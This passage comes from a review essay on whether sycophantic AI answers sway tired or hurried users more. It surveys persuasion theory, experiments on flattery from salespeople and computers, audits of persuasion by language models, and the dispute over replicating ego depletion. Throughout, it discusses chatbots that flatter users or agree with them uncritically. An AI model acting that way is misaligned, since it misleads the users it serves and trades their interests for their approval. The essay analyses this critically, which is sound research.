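where *s* stands for the sycophantic answer and *c* for the candid one. The added shift is larger for tired users only if the sycophantic answer's advantage in cues is greater than its advantage in arguments. Empty praise meets this condition when the candid adviser takes no side. But if the candid adviser has strong objections, even empty praise adds less for the tired user (3.2 + 1.0 = 4.2) than for the attentive one (0.8 + 4.0 = 4.8). The attentive user would have listened to the objections, so replacing them with praise costs that user more. The tired user would have missed most of them anyway.

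This result assumes that the candid adviser uses only arguments. An adviser who opens with a blunt warning also gives a cue against the plan that a tired reader can take in. If that cue had a pull of −4, praise would add 7.4 points for the tired user and 5.6 for the attentive one, so the claim would hold again.

The formula covers only the immediate effect. If careful thought makes opinions last, an attentive user convinced by slanted arguments may still hold and defend the view weeks later, while a tired user who went along with praise may have half forgotten it. Fatigue would then matter most for decisions made on the spot, such as sending an email or buying something, and least for beliefs that do damage slowly, such as a one-sided view of a marriage.

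### Messages people already agree with

Most of this research used messages that people opposed. Chaiken chose the two positions in the first experiment partly because students disagreed with both. A sycophantic answer supports something the user already thinks or wants, so scrutiny may have a different effect.

Distraction makes weak arguments more persuasive because it stops people from thinking of objections. A student who hears a weak case for a policy they dislike can normally think of objections easily. But a user who already believes they were right in a quarrel has few objections to an AI answer that agrees. Most of their thoughts will probably support the answer, so tiredness could even make it less convincing by cutting those thoughts short.

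People are also likely to resist defensively when a warning suggests that a message will attack their existing views, according to *Forewarned and forearmed*, Wood and Quinn's (2003) review of research on warnings of persuasion. Agreement gives them no such reason to be on guard. Warnings can have the opposite effect too, since people who expect a very persuasive message sometimes shift towards its position before hearing it, apparently because giving way later would hurt their self-esteem.

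Attentive users may still have doubts that help them resist a sycophantic answer, since people often ask for advice when they are undecided. Someone who wants to leave a job may also worry about rent, and if they read an encouraging answer carefully, they may notice that it never mentions money. Careful reading should therefore protect people who have doubts more than people who are already sure. Those who are sure can still benefit from checking the facts, but they have to look for evidence against a conclusion they like.

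Researchers also need to measure the effects of opposing and agreeable messages differently. A student who goes from disagreeing with a message to agreeing with it has clearly changed their mind, but a user who already agrees can't move far. Sycophancy may instead make that user more certain, more extreme or more willing to act. The experiments on political opinions found the first two effects. Views became more extreme in response to one-sided facts rather than validation alone, as the theories predict if people were paying attention.

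### How AI models persuade

Whether everyday sycophancy works mainly through arguments or through cues depends partly on what AI models write. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) counted the persuasive techniques that five models used when people had asked only for information or advice. They took questions from four Reddit forums, on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations, and generated 6,000 conversations in which a language model played the user. For comparison, they told the AI to be persuasive in some of the conversations. One of the five models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then labelled the techniques in the replies.

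The models used at least one persuasion technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies, without any instruction to persuade. They appealed to logic in 68.9% of replies, compared with 22.6% of popular human comments on the same Reddit posts. The human comments appealed more to negative emotions and personal experience. Poungpeth and colleagues conclude that AI persuasion mostly takes the central route, while human persuasion tends to take the peripheral route. If they are right, attentive users may be more susceptible to slanted answers than the claim about tired users suggests.

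Mental health was an exception, with models giving encouragement in 53.1% of replies, compared with 19.6% overall, and using more affirmation and compliments. The claim may therefore fit conversations about feelings better than conversations about facts, since low scrutiny should help empty praise more than other kinds of sycophancy. The simulated users' style made much less difference than the topic. The 15 styles included venting and arguing but not tiredness or hurry, so the study can't show whether models write differently to tired or rushed users.

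The audit measured what the models wrote, not whether it changed anyone's mind. It also counted persuasive techniques whether or not the reply agreed with the user, so it did not measure sycophancy. A logical appeal can also work as a cue rather than as an argument. A tired user may accept a long answer with numbered reasons because it looks well thought out, without following any of the steps. Chaiken's results don't rule this out. Even students with little reason to think carefully changed their opinions somewhat more after six arguments than after two, although the difference was not significant.

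Research on how well AI persuades people is also inconclusive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans (g = 0.02, where 0.2 would count as a small effect). Results varied a lot between studies, so a logical style may help in some settings, but it doesn't make AI more persuasive everywhere.

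*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) suggests that AI persuasion depends on more than relevant information. Moore and colleagues asked OpenAI's model o3 to persuade a target to choose one of three policy proposals. In one experiment, the target was a computer program that changed its choice only when it received facts relevant to its goals. When o3 had to find out what information the program had and what its goals were, it did no better than chance, while human persuaders did moderately well. But when the targets were people, o3 outperformed the human persuaders. Moore and colleagues think it may have succeeded through rhetoric. If so, AI answers that seem logical persuade partly through features that a rushed reader could also respond to.

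### Objections to the theories

The most direct challenge came from Many Labs 3, a project that repeated ten psychological findings at about 20 sites. One finding came from a 1983 experiment in which Cacioppo, Petty and Morris asked students to read strong or weak arguments for a new compulsory exam. Students rated the strong arguments higher, and the difference was larger among those with a high need for cognition. That interaction accounted for 17% of the variation that other factors didn't explain. In Many Labs 3, with 2,365 participants, it accounted for almost none.

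The replication measured need for cognition with only six questions, which made the scores less reliable. Its strong and weak arguments also differed much less in their effect than the original ones, and if the arguments are nearly equal, careful thinkers have little difference to notice. But the similarity of the arguments may not explain the result, because the interaction between need for cognition and argument strength was no stronger, and may have been weaker, at sites where participants saw a bigger difference between the arguments.

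Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017) replied with an experiment in which a revised procedure produced the interaction and the Many Labs 3 procedure did not. Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017), in *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, then repeated the comparison in nine places with 1,219 people. The revised procedure did produce the interaction, but a much smaller one. Its f², the variation the interaction explains divided by the variation left unexplained, was 0.025. The 17% in the original study is equivalent to an f² of about 0.20, eight times as large, perhaps partly because that study left out people with middling scores. Ebersole and colleagues found no reliable evidence that the revised procedure worked better than the Many Labs 3 one.

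Need for cognition is a trait, so these results don't show that distraction or tiredness has no effect. A 2015 meta-analysis by Carpenter, which Simply Psychology summarises, combined 134 effects and broadly confirmed the theory's main prediction. But the replications suggest that differences in people's willingness to think may change the effect of arguments only slightly. Researchers studying tired users and sycophantic AI should plan for a small interaction, and would need hundreds or thousands of participants to detect it. Experiments that tried to reduce elaboration by tiring people's self-control also rely on the disputed idea of ego depletion.

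Another objection is that the theory defines argument quality in a circular way. Researchers usually test arguments on other people first, and call an argument strong if careful readers respond with mostly favourable thoughts and weak if they respond with mostly unfavourable ones. It is then no surprise that strong arguments persuade careful readers. But the experiments also show that strong and weak arguments differ less in persuasiveness when readers are distracted or indifferent, which the definition does not guarantee. A "strong" argument in this research is one that convinces people who think about it, whether or not it is true. It can consist of accurate facts and leave out every inconvenient one, so careful readers who reject weak arguments may still accept misleading ones.

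The psychologist Arie Kruglanski doubts that there are two routes. In his unimodel, people handle arguments and cues in the same way, as evidence for a conclusion. "An expert recommends it" and "it cut costs by a third" each support a conclusion if the reader accepts a further assumption, such as that experts are usually right. He argues that experiments seem to show two processes because their cues are usually short and simple and their arguments long and difficult. If researchers made the information about the expert long and the argument short, inattentive people should rely on the argument.

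The unimodel also predicts that tiredness and hurry matter, but in its account tired users go by whatever is easiest to take in, whether that is praise or a reason. "He shouted first, so you were right to leave" is an argument, and an exhausted person can follow it at once. A candid answer that takes six paragraphs to explain both sides of the quarrel would lose most of its effect on the same person. If Kruglanski is right, a test of whether sycophancy does more harm to tired users has to match the sycophantic and candid answers for length and difficulty. Otherwise, tired users might prefer the sycophantic answer simply because it is easier to read.

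## Seeing through flattery, and the effort it takes

In theories of persuasion, praise is a cue that people rely on more when they think less. But people can suspect the motive behind praise, unlike a cue such as a message's length. A customer told that a jacket takes years off him may feel pleased, then remember that the shop assistant earns commission and discount the compliment. If doubting the compliment takes effort, a tired or hurried person may never do it.

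On this two-step account of discounting, the favourable impression forms almost automatically. Correcting it takes more work, because the person has to think about the speaker's situation, infer a motive and adjust the impression to allow for it. In symbols, the average impression that praise leaves is

impression = *P* − *q* × *D*

where *P* is the first favourable reaction, *D* is how much people take off it once they suspect a motive, and *q* is the chance that they get that far. If fatigue lowers *q* from *q*ᵣ (rested) to *q*ₜ (tired) and changes nothing else, it raises the average impression by (*q*ᵣ − *q*ₜ) × *D*. A candid adviser gives no unearned praise and so leaves nothing to discount, which means that this difference is also the interaction that the claim about tired users needs. The formula is a simplification rather than anyone's published model, but it shows two ways for the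 claim to fail. The difference is zero if people have no suspicions to apply, and also if suspicion takes no effort.

Some evidence that discounting takes effort comes from research unrelated to praise. People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Menon and Raghubir (2003) found that people short of mental capacity went back to relying on this feeling of ease even when they had information that should have made them disregard it, because they noticed the ease without the effort needed to use the information.

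### Praise in a hurry

In 1990 William Swann and colleagues tested whether people need time to turn down praise. As Ashokkumar and Swann (2020) recount in *The Saboteur Within*, participants chose to interact with either someone who had evaluated them favourably or someone who had done so unfavourably. Those who had to choose quickly picked the favourable evaluator, whatever they thought of themselves. With more time, people with a low opinion of themselves picked the unfavourable one. Rehearsing a phone number while choosing had much the same effect as being rushed.

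Swann explains that people recognize praise at once, but have to recall their view of themselves and compare it with the praise before they can notice a mismatch. In a later study, participants thought aloud as they chose between evaluators. Even those with a low opinion of themselves liked the favourable evaluation at first, before they began to doubt it. One remarked that it "sounds good" but that the other evaluator "seems to know more about me". Hixon and Swann (1993) concluded more broadly that anything that keeps people from consulting their view of themselves will also weaken their self-insight.

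Both hurry and mental load therefore made people prefer praise to criticism, which fits the claim about tired users. But the criticism matched what these people believed about themselves and was not necessarily accurate, so someone with unfairly low self-esteem may be better off with the evaluator they chose in a hurry. People with a high opinion of themselves chose the praise either way, so extra time made no difference to them. The same is true of a user who already thinks their business plan is excellent, because praise for the plan doesn't conflict with anything they believe.

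Dozens of studies support the general idea that people prefer feedback that fits their view of themselves, according to Ayduk and three co-authors in *Consistency over Flattery* (2013). People also consider such feedback more accurate. These studies support Swann's account of what people do when they have time, but they don't replicate the experiments on hurry and mental load.

Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta (2010) tested flattery with an obvious motive. According to their university, HKUST in Hong Kong, people read a department store's leaflet that praised their fashion sense, and some then had only five seconds to answer each question about it. The rushed group rated the leaflet more favourably, and the store as more sincere, than people with no time limit. The limit applied only to answering, so hurry probably made it harder to discount the flattery rather than to understand the leaflet.

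That comparison alone can't rule out that hurried people judge every store more favorably. Another experiment added a second store whose leaflet contained no flattery, and people chose a coupon from one of the two. Among those who chose immediately, 54% took the flattering store's coupon, compared with 80% of those who chose three days later.

Chan and Sengupta conclude that discounting flattery does not erase the first favourable reaction to it. They say in their abstract, which appears in the American Marketing Association's *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals*, that the two reactions coexist and that the favourable one has more influence on later behaviour. If the same is true of chatbots, an alert user who sees through some flattery on Monday may by Thursday be as well disposed towards the chatbot as a tired user who never doubted it, because the alert user's protection wears off.

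Chaiken's flattering administrator had less influence after ten days, at least on students who had little reason to think about the topic. This is compatible with the coupon results, because Chaiken measured opinions about a policy, while the coupons were used to measure liking for the flatterer. A user who rereads a resignation letter the next morning can judge it afresh, but the delay may not help one who remembers only that the chatbot was encouraging.

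In a third experiment, people learned that the flattering store had drawbacks, such as high prices. Their considered opinion of it fell, but their automatic opinion did not. Flattery did not affect people who had first written about one of their own good qualities, perhaps because they needed a compliment less. The three experiments support one another, but the same researchers ran them all, so they are not independent replications.

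### Salespeople with obvious and hidden motives

People easily suspect flattery from a shop, but *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge* (Campbell and Kirmani, 2000) examines what happens when the motive is harder to see. Persuasion knowledge is what people know about how and why others try to influence them. The researchers compared customers, who are mentally busy because they have to take part in the conversation, with observers, who are not. The salesperson paid a compliment either before the purchase, when it could help close the sale, or afterwards, when the motive was less obvious (Chen Xing, *Notes on Campbell & Kirmani (2000)*).

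When the motive was obvious, customers and observers both used their persuasion knowledge to judge the salesperson. When the motive was less obvious, customers used that knowledge less than observers did and thought the salesperson was more sincere. In the formula, mental load lowers *q* only if working out the motive takes some thought.

Comparing customers with observers doesn't isolate the effect of mental load, because customers also receive the compliment and may want to believe it. But Campbell and Kirmani found that customers became more suspicious after something unrelated to shopping reminded them of persuasion motives. This is easier to explain if the motive hadn't occurred to them than if they were unwilling to see it.

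The difference between customers and observers also suggests that chatbot users may be worse at noticing flattery than the observers who read Rehani and colleagues' transcripts. Observers are not neutral either. Chan and Sengupta argue in *Observing flattery* that people who see someone else receive a compliment spontaneously compare themselves with that person, so their immediate reaction can differ from their considered one.

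Kelley Main, Darren Dahl and Peter Darke (2007) found evidence that suspicion doesn't always take effort. In *Suspicious minds*, Ray reports that 102 people bought sunglasses at a kiosk and then rated how trustworthy the sales clerk was. The clerk flattered some customers before they bought, flattered others afterwards and only chatted with the rest. Customers were suspicious of flattery even after they had paid, when it could no longer win the sale. The researchers call this a "sinister attribution error", meaning that people assume a bad motive without good reason. Darke thinks years of advertising have made distrust the default.

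Campbell and Kirmani had found that busy customers were fairly trusting of compliments that came after a purchase. Several experiments supported their predictions, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement. If suspicion is automatic, tired people may discount flattery as much as anyone else. They may even dismiss sound advice because it came with a compliment. But the sunglasses study measured trust in the clerk, and the coupon experiment suggests that people can distrust a flatterer and still favour them later.

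### Computers that flatter

Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, had 41 people work on a task with a computer that gave them sincere praise, flattery or generic feedback. People in the flattery group knew that the praise had nothing to do with how well they did. They still felt better, thought they had performed better and viewed the computer more favourably than people who got generic feedback. They responded similarly to people who received sincere praise, but with about 14 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

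In *AI's Honey Trap*, Mishra (2024) offers an explanation based on an experiment published in 2006. Praise from another person for an easy task can sound insulting because it implies low expectations. Mishra had computers praise or criticize people for their results on easy and hard tasks, and people preferred the praise in every case because they took it at face value. But in an experiment reported in *Criticism or Praise?* (Bracken, Jeffres and Neuendorf, 2004), people who received written criticism from a computer thought the computer was more intelligent.

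If people never look for a motive behind a computer's praise, *D* is zero. They make no correction that fatigue could remove, so flattery would influence alert and tired users equally.

Later experiments suggest that people do become suspicious of flattering computers. In Lee (2008), participants played a trivia game with a computer that they knew might give wrong answers. Flattery improved their impression of the computer only when it used text with a cartoon character, and only among women. Flattery also made participants more suspicious of the computer and less likely to follow its suggestions.

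*What Triggers Social Responses to Flattering Computers?* (Lee, 2010) varied both flattery and mental load, which makes it one of the closest tests of the claim about tired users. People with only one task found a flattering computer more socially attractive than one that made generic comments, but they were also more suspicious of its claims and more likely to dismiss its answer. When people had a second task to do at the same time, flattery no longer made them more suspicious or more likely to dismiss the answer.

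This interaction is in the direction the claim predicts. The backlash against flattery disappeared when people were distracted, but that doesn't mean flattery made them more trusting than generic comments would have. The backlash also protects people only when the computer is wrong, since a user who dismisses a correct answer because of a compliment ends up worse off. The computer was also praising people's performance, whereas a sycophantic chatbot often agrees with their opinions.

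Another experiment in the same paper fits the two-step account less well. Flattery made people who scored low on rational thinking less likely to accept the computer's suggestions, but it didn't have this effect on people who scored high. If discounting flattery depends on careful thought, the opposite should have happened. The low scorers may have rejected flattery by rule of thumb, as people with depleted self-control may also do.

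Experience with computers does not reliably help people resist flattery. Johnson and Gardner (2005), in *Effects of Team-Based Computer Interaction*, describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which flattery from a computer worked on experienced users but not on inexperienced ones. The experienced users tended to believe what the computer told them.

Other researchers have thus replicated Fogg and Nass's result only for some users and some kinds of computer. The theory behind it, that people treat computers as if they were human, is also in dispute. Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) tested another of its predictions in *Are People Polite to Computers?*, and a 2020 attempt to reproduce their finding with a robot failed. In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) rejects the theory for the kind of machine Fogg and Nass used. These doubts may matter less for chatbots,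 which converse much more like people than computers did in 1997.

### Why a chatbot's motive is harder to see

A customer knows that a salesperson wants a sale. A chatbot earns no commission, and its developer benefits from flattery only indirectly, for example when satisfied users come back. Most users probably have little reason to think about this benefit during a conversation, so a chatbot's praise is more like a salesperson's compliment after a purchase than one before it. By Campbell and Kirmani's reasoning, mental load should then affect whether users see through the praise.

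Thinking about the motive does not always make people more sceptical. In four studies, Isaac and Grayson's *Beyond Skepticism* found that using persuasion knowledge can make people see a source as more credible. A user may wonder why a chatbot agreed with them, decide that a machine has no reason to flatter anyone and trust it more. What users know may also matter. According to Xing's notes on Campbell and Kirmani, knowledge of sellers' motives made people suspicious, but general knowledge of their tactics did not. Someone may therefore know that chatbots flatter people and still not discount the flattery, because they haven't considered who gains from it.

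In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with chatbots based on GPT-4o. The chatbots either adopted the user's opinion or kept presenting both sides, and either paid compliments or stayed neutral in tone. Participants then rated the chatbot's authenticity on a seven-point scale, including whether it was "pretending something just to please its users". The table shows the average ratings, where higher means more authentic.

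| Tone | Adopted the user's opinion | Presented both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Participants found the chatbot that agreed with users less authentic than the one that presented both sides when the chatbots were complimentary, but more authentic when they were neutral. Sun and Wang suggest that people accept agreement on its own but question the motive when it comes with praise. The result needs to be replicated, because the interaction effect was small (p = 0.033) and participants rated the complimentary chatbots only slightly more complimentary than the neutral ones (4.97 against 4.81).

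If Sun and Wang are right, attentive people discount gushing agreement but not subtle agreement. Tiredness would then matter most for flattery that is neither blatant nor well hidden, because users would doubt it only after some thought, which a tired user might not give it. Tiredness would matter less at the extremes, since almost anyone would suspect a chatbot that calls every idea brilliant and hardly anyone would suspect one that calmly lists reasons why the user is right. The effect of tiredness would also be smaller if people correct for chatbots' usual slant out of habit, as Conlon and Schwardmann's decoding model allows.

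These experiments made people hurried or mentally busy, but not tired or indifferent. They show how people respond to flattery when they can't discount it, but not when they can and are reluctant to make the effort.

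## Ego depletion and the dispute over its replication

Hurry and mental load affect people while they are judging a message, but other experiments have tested people who had just finished a demanding task and had no distractions. Most of these concern ego depletion, the claim that exerting self-control on one task leaves less of it for the next. If the claim is right, a user who spent the day being patient with rude customers should have less self-control left that evening to question a chatbot's praise. Several experiments found that depleted people were easier to persuade, but large replications have since found that depletion has little or no effect on self-control.

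### The strength model

In *Ego Depletion* (1998), Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues suggested that people draw on a single limited resource whenever they resist an impulse, hide a feeling or make a meaningful choice. In their first experiment, people who had to eat radishes and resist tempting chocolates later gave up sooner on unsolvable puzzles than people who hadn't had to resist the chocolates. In another, people who had suppressed their emotions later did worse at anagrams. The theory became known as the strength model because it treats self-control as a muscle that tires with use.

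Nearly all the evidence comes from experiments with two tasks. Researchers randomly assign people a first task that requires self-control or a similar one that doesn't, then give everyone the same second task. If the people whose first task required self-control do worse on the second, the researchers infer that the first task used up some of their self-control. In one common version of the first task, everyone starts by crossing out every letter "e" on a page of text. One group does the same on a second page, while the other has to restrain this new habit and leave some of the e's alone, depending on whether there is a vowel nearby.

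A drop in performance doesn't prove that a resource has run low. Michael Inzlicht and Brandon Schmeichel suggested in 2012 that people who have made an effort become less willing to make another and more drawn to things they enjoy. A chatbot user who merely doesn't feel like checking an answer might still do so if the stakes were high enough, whereas one who has run out of a resource can't check it properly however much depends on it.

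### Experiments on depletion and persuasion

Resisting a message may take self-control, because people have to think of objections and apply them to what they are reading. Wheeler, Briñol and Hermann (2007), in *Resistance to persuasion as self-regulation*, gave people a depleting task or an easier one, then a message supporting a policy they disliked. Depleted people resisted the message less, mainly when its arguments were specious. Strong arguments convinced both groups about equally.

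Burkley (2008) found a different pattern in four studies. Resisting a message left people with less self-control for a later task, and depleted people were easier to persuade, particularly with strong arguments. Burkley's explanation is that strong arguments take more effort to resist. The paper's abstract appears in the blog post *Is offering candy to dieters a great way to sell them a car?* (2011).

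Both results could be right if depletion matters only for arguments that people can refute with some effort. It would make no difference to arguments so weak that almost anyone can dismiss them, or so strong that hardly anyone can. The researchers chose their own strong and weak arguments, and Burkley's strong ones may have been about as hard to refute as Wheeler and colleagues' weak ones. But this explanation could fit almost any pattern of results, so it would need a test with arguments of several strengths. Neither result matches the effect of distraction, which makes strong arguments less persuasive.

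If Wheeler and colleagues are right, depleted users should be most vulnerable to a chatbot that gives silly reasons for agreeing with them. If Burkley is right, they should be most vulnerable to plausible, one-sided reasons, which are probably more common than silly ones in answers from current models.

People may change their minds without changing what they do. In *When attitudes and habits don't correspond*, Itzchakov, Uziel and Wood measured both opinions and behaviour in three experiments. All the students first copied out a text, but the depleted group had to do so in their second language, with their weaker hand, leaving out every space and every "e". The table compares depleted students with the others after a persuasive message, with opinions on a nine-point scale.

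| Students | Message | Opinion (depleted, others) | Behaviour (depleted, others) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 who ate meat | Video promoting a vegan diet | In favour of veganism: 6.36, 5.51 | Chose a vegan restaurant: 48%, 52% |
| 104, half of whom saw the message | Video about kindness | In favour of helping others: 8.14, 7.31 | Average donation in shekels: 2.86, 4.83 |
| 137 | Article on the dangers of sugar | In favour of sugar: 3.67, 4.57 | Chose a sugary drink: 67%, 58% |

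In all three experiments, the message had more influence on the opinions of depleted students but no more influence on their behaviour. In the second experiment, depleted students gave less money than the others. Students who watched an unrelated video instead of the one about kindness had similar opinions whether or not they were depleted, so the copying task alone did not make people more favourable.

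Itzchakov and colleagues think that depleted people fall back on habits. In the third experiment, depleted students chose drinks they were more used to. If this is right, the fourth premise of the argument about tired users, that they act on or keep believing what they accept, may often be false. A depleted user might agree with a chatbot that they should quit their job and still go to work the next morning.

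In *The Effect of Regulatory Depletion on Attitude Certainty*, Wan, Rucker and colleagues found the opposite relationship between opinions and behaviour. They ran three experiments with 54, 55 and 117 students in Hong Kong. In the first, some students spent six minutes trying not to think of a white bear, and then everyone saw an advertisement for a new cracker. The researchers stressed that the students' opinions were important so that the students would read it carefully. The students depleted by the white bear task liked the cracker about as much as the others did but were more certain of their opinion. Among those who liked it, 83% of the depleted students bought a packet, compared with 55% of the others.

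In the second experiment, depleted students believed they had read an advertisement more thoroughly, which may explain this certainty. In the third, depleted students were no better or worse than the others at distinguishing strong arguments from weak ones. After the students had read the advertisement, the researchers told some of them that tired people process information more thoroughly and others that tired people process it less thoroughly. Depleted students rated their certainty at 6.59 out of 9 if they had heard that tired people are more thorough, and at 5.62 if they had heard the opposite. They apparently judged how carefully they had read partly by how tired they felt.

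Habit might explain why Wan and colleagues' results differ from Itzchakov and colleagues'. The students in Israel could fall back on habits such as eating meat, keeping their money or drinking their usual drink, but people have no habit to fall back on with a new cracker. If so, sycophancy would do more harm to depleted users when a decision is unfamiliar, such as a first investment, or when the chatbot approves of something they already tend to do.

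Depletion can also make people harder to persuade. In four experiments, Janssen and Fennis (2017, *Mindless resistance to persuasion*) found that people with low self-control resisted more than others when they had a simple reason to. The reason was a broken norm of returning favours, a disclaimer on an advertisement or other people's negative responses. A depleted user who has heard that chatbots flatter people might likewise dismiss an answer without considering whether it is right.

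Warnings may help depleted people in another way. In the experiments in *Forewarned is forearmed*, depleted people who knew someone was about to try to influence them resisted as well as people who were not depleted. The researchers believe the warning made them save what self-control they had left.

Like most research on persuasion, these experiments mainly used messages that people were inclined to resist, so their results may not apply to a chatbot that agrees with its users. If depletion is not real, the results need another explanation.

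### How a medium effect shrank

In 2010 Martin Hagger and three colleagues combined 198 experiments on depletion and found an average effect of d = 0.62 (reported in Radel, Gruet and Barzykowski, 2019, *Testing the ego-depletion effect in optimized conditions*). On average, depleted people did worse than others by 0.62 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call a medium effect. The meta-analysis's list of studies, *Ego Depletion and Self-Control*, includes the papers by Wheeler and colleagues and by Burkley, so doubts about this body of research apply to them too.

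Evan Carter and Michael McCullough argued in 2014 that publication bias had inflated the average. Journals are more likely to publish an experiment that finds an effect than one that doesn't. A small experiment can reach statistical significance only if its result is large, so the small experiments that get published tend to exaggerate. One way to correct for this is to fit a line through the published results,

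*d* = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × *SE*

where *SE* is an experiment's standard error, which is larger when it has fewer participants. The intercept *b*₀ estimates what an extremely large experiment would find. Suppose, to take invented figures, that experiments with a standard error of 0.3 find an average effect of 0.6 and those with a standard error of 0.1 find 0.2. The line then falls to zero as the standard error does, which suggests that there is no real effect.

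When Carter, McCullough and two colleagues corrected a new collection of studies in 2015, the effect was close to zero. Such corrections are not conclusive, because small experiments can have larger effects for legitimate reasons, for example if researchers recruit fewer people when they expect a strong result. Corrected estimates also differ. Radel and colleagues describe a later meta-analysis that included only tasks directly connected to self-control and found an effect of 0.24 after correction.

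Other experiments measure people's hand-grip performance before and after the depleting task. This makes an effect easier to detect, because each person is compared with themselves. But Schimmack, in *Why Frontiers Should Retract Baumeister's Critique of Carter's Meta-Analysis*, found clear evidence of publication bias even in these experiments.

To avoid publication bias, Hagger organised a replication in 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants and a procedure fixed in advance. Words appeared on a screen, and participants pressed a key if a word contained an "e". The depleted group had to not press it if the "e" was next to or one letter away from another vowel. After seven and a half minutes, everyone did a second task that tested how well they could ignore distracting information. The average effect was 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero.

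Baumeister and Vohs (2016), in *Misguided Effort With Elusive Implications*, replied that the first task had not depleted anyone. Baumeister had suggested several established procedures, but the organisers wanted computerised tasks that did not depend on language or culture. The organisers therefore chose a recent method that neither Baumeister nor Vohs had tried. Baumeister and Vohs called the decision to use mostly untested procedures "foolish". In the usual version of the task, people first get used to crossing out every "e". Participants in the replication never formed this habit, so they had no impulse to restrain, and they found the task frustrating rather than tiring.

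Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016) answered *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications* in a commentary. They argued that people under time pressure must suppress an urge to respond as soon as they see an "e". Earlier experiments had also found depletion without a habit-forming stage. They pointed out that sceptics had not run the replication, since researchers at all but one of the laboratories had expected a meaningful effect. Only three laboratories found an effect that differed from zero, and one of those effects was in the opposite direction to the one predicted. Hagger and Chatzisarantis still believe that depletion is real and resembles mental fatigue, but they doubt that short experiments with two tasks can reliably produce it.

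In a commentary on *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, Dang (2016) reanalysed data from 2,058 of the participants. The depleted group was not significantly more tired than the other group, which supports Baumeister and Vohs. Among depleted participants, those who said they had put more effort into the first task did worse on the second, a pattern that did not appear in the other group. Baumeister and Vohs describe this as a result about reported fatigue, but in Dang's published analysis the interaction was significant only for effort. The researchers did not assign people to make more or less effort, so those who found the first task a strain may have been worse at both tasks, although that should have shown up in the other group as well.

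Many Labs 3, which also repeated the experiment on need for cognition, offered another test. Its participants did a series of tasks in varying order. The tasks included a Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a word's letters and ignore the colour the word spells, and a set of anagrams, some of them impossible. *Searching for the bottom of the ego well* (Vadillo, Gold and Osman, 2018) compared 1,059 people who did the Stroop task before the anagrams with 1,003 who did it afterwards.

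Once Vadillo and colleagues adjusted for how late in the session the anagrams came, people who had already done the Stroop task persisted only about half a second less, out of a maximum of four minutes, with a margin of error of about six seconds either way. The Stroop task is a standard depleting task and clearly requires people to override a habit, so the objection to the 23-laboratory replication does not apply to it. But they also found that people gave up only slightly sooner towards the end of the session, so persistence at anagrams may be a poor measure of any kind of fatigue.

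### Longer tasks and stronger tests

If short tasks are too weak to deplete people, longer ones should work better. Radel and colleagues had people do a Stroop task for an hour. One version made them override a word's meaning in three quarters of the trials, and the other never did. Before and after the Stroop task, everyone did another task in which a signal's position on the screen could mislead them. In a study of 82 people, misleading positions slowed the group given the harder version by 17 milliseconds before the Stroop task and 25 after it, with no significant change in the other group. A second study, in which 52 people did both versions, showed no depletion effect, and Radel and colleagues could not easily explain why the results differed.

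Katie Garrison and colleagues at Texas A&M University ran two relatively large studies and registered their hypotheses and methods in advance. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, they called their results "the strongest evidence yet of the ego depletion effect". The magazine also reports that Mario Wenzel and colleagues found much less reason to worry about depletion in daily life, concluding that it becomes meaningless over longer periods.

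Two replications in 2021 again used many laboratories. Junhua Dang and colleagues tested 1,775 people in 12 laboratories on a Stroop task and then on a task that required looking away from a sudden signal. They found a small but statistically significant effect of 0.10.

The other was the project that Baumeister and Vohs had promised in their reply. Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, tested 3,531 people in 36 laboratories. They asked experts on depletion to suggest tasks, and the laboratories judged which would work best. Twenty laboratories used the "e" task with its habit-forming stage, then measured how long people kept trying to trace figures, most of which were impossible. In the other 16, people wrote a story for five minutes, and the depleted group had to avoid every word containing an "a" or an "n".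 Both groups then estimated quantities such as the number of seeds in a watermelon.

The researchers excluded 30% of participants under rules set in advance, for reasons such as making too many mistakes or using a phone. Among the rest, the effect was 0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.14. When they included everyone, the effect was 0.08 and statistically significant, but this analysis was exploratory.

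They also compared the hypothesis that depletion has no effect with the hypothesis that it has an effect of around 0.30, roughly halfway between the estimates from the meta-analysis and the 23-laboratory replication. The results were 4.4 times as likely if depletion has no effect as if it has an effect of that size. This is evidence against a moderate effect, but it doesn't rule out a very small one.

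Weak first tasks are unlikely to explain these results, because the depleted groups rated their tasks as much more difficult and effortful, by an average of 1.64 standard deviations. In 2016, Baumeister and Vohs had described writing without "a" and "n" as depleting because it goes against a lifelong habit. The difference in how demanding people found the hard and easy versions was much larger for this task than for the "e" task. Yet it had almost no effect on people's estimates (d = 0.01), while the "e" task reduced the time people spent tracing figures (d = 0.15).

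Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, blame the second tasks instead. They see no reason why guessing the number of seeds in a watermelon should take self-control, especially since answers are scored by how close they are to what other people typically say, not to the true number. They also point out that giving up on an unsolvable figure can be sensible, and that crossing out e's for 15 minutes is boring enough to deplete the comparison group too. Since each laboratory used one of two fixed pairs of tasks, nobody can tell whether the writing task would have affected persistence.

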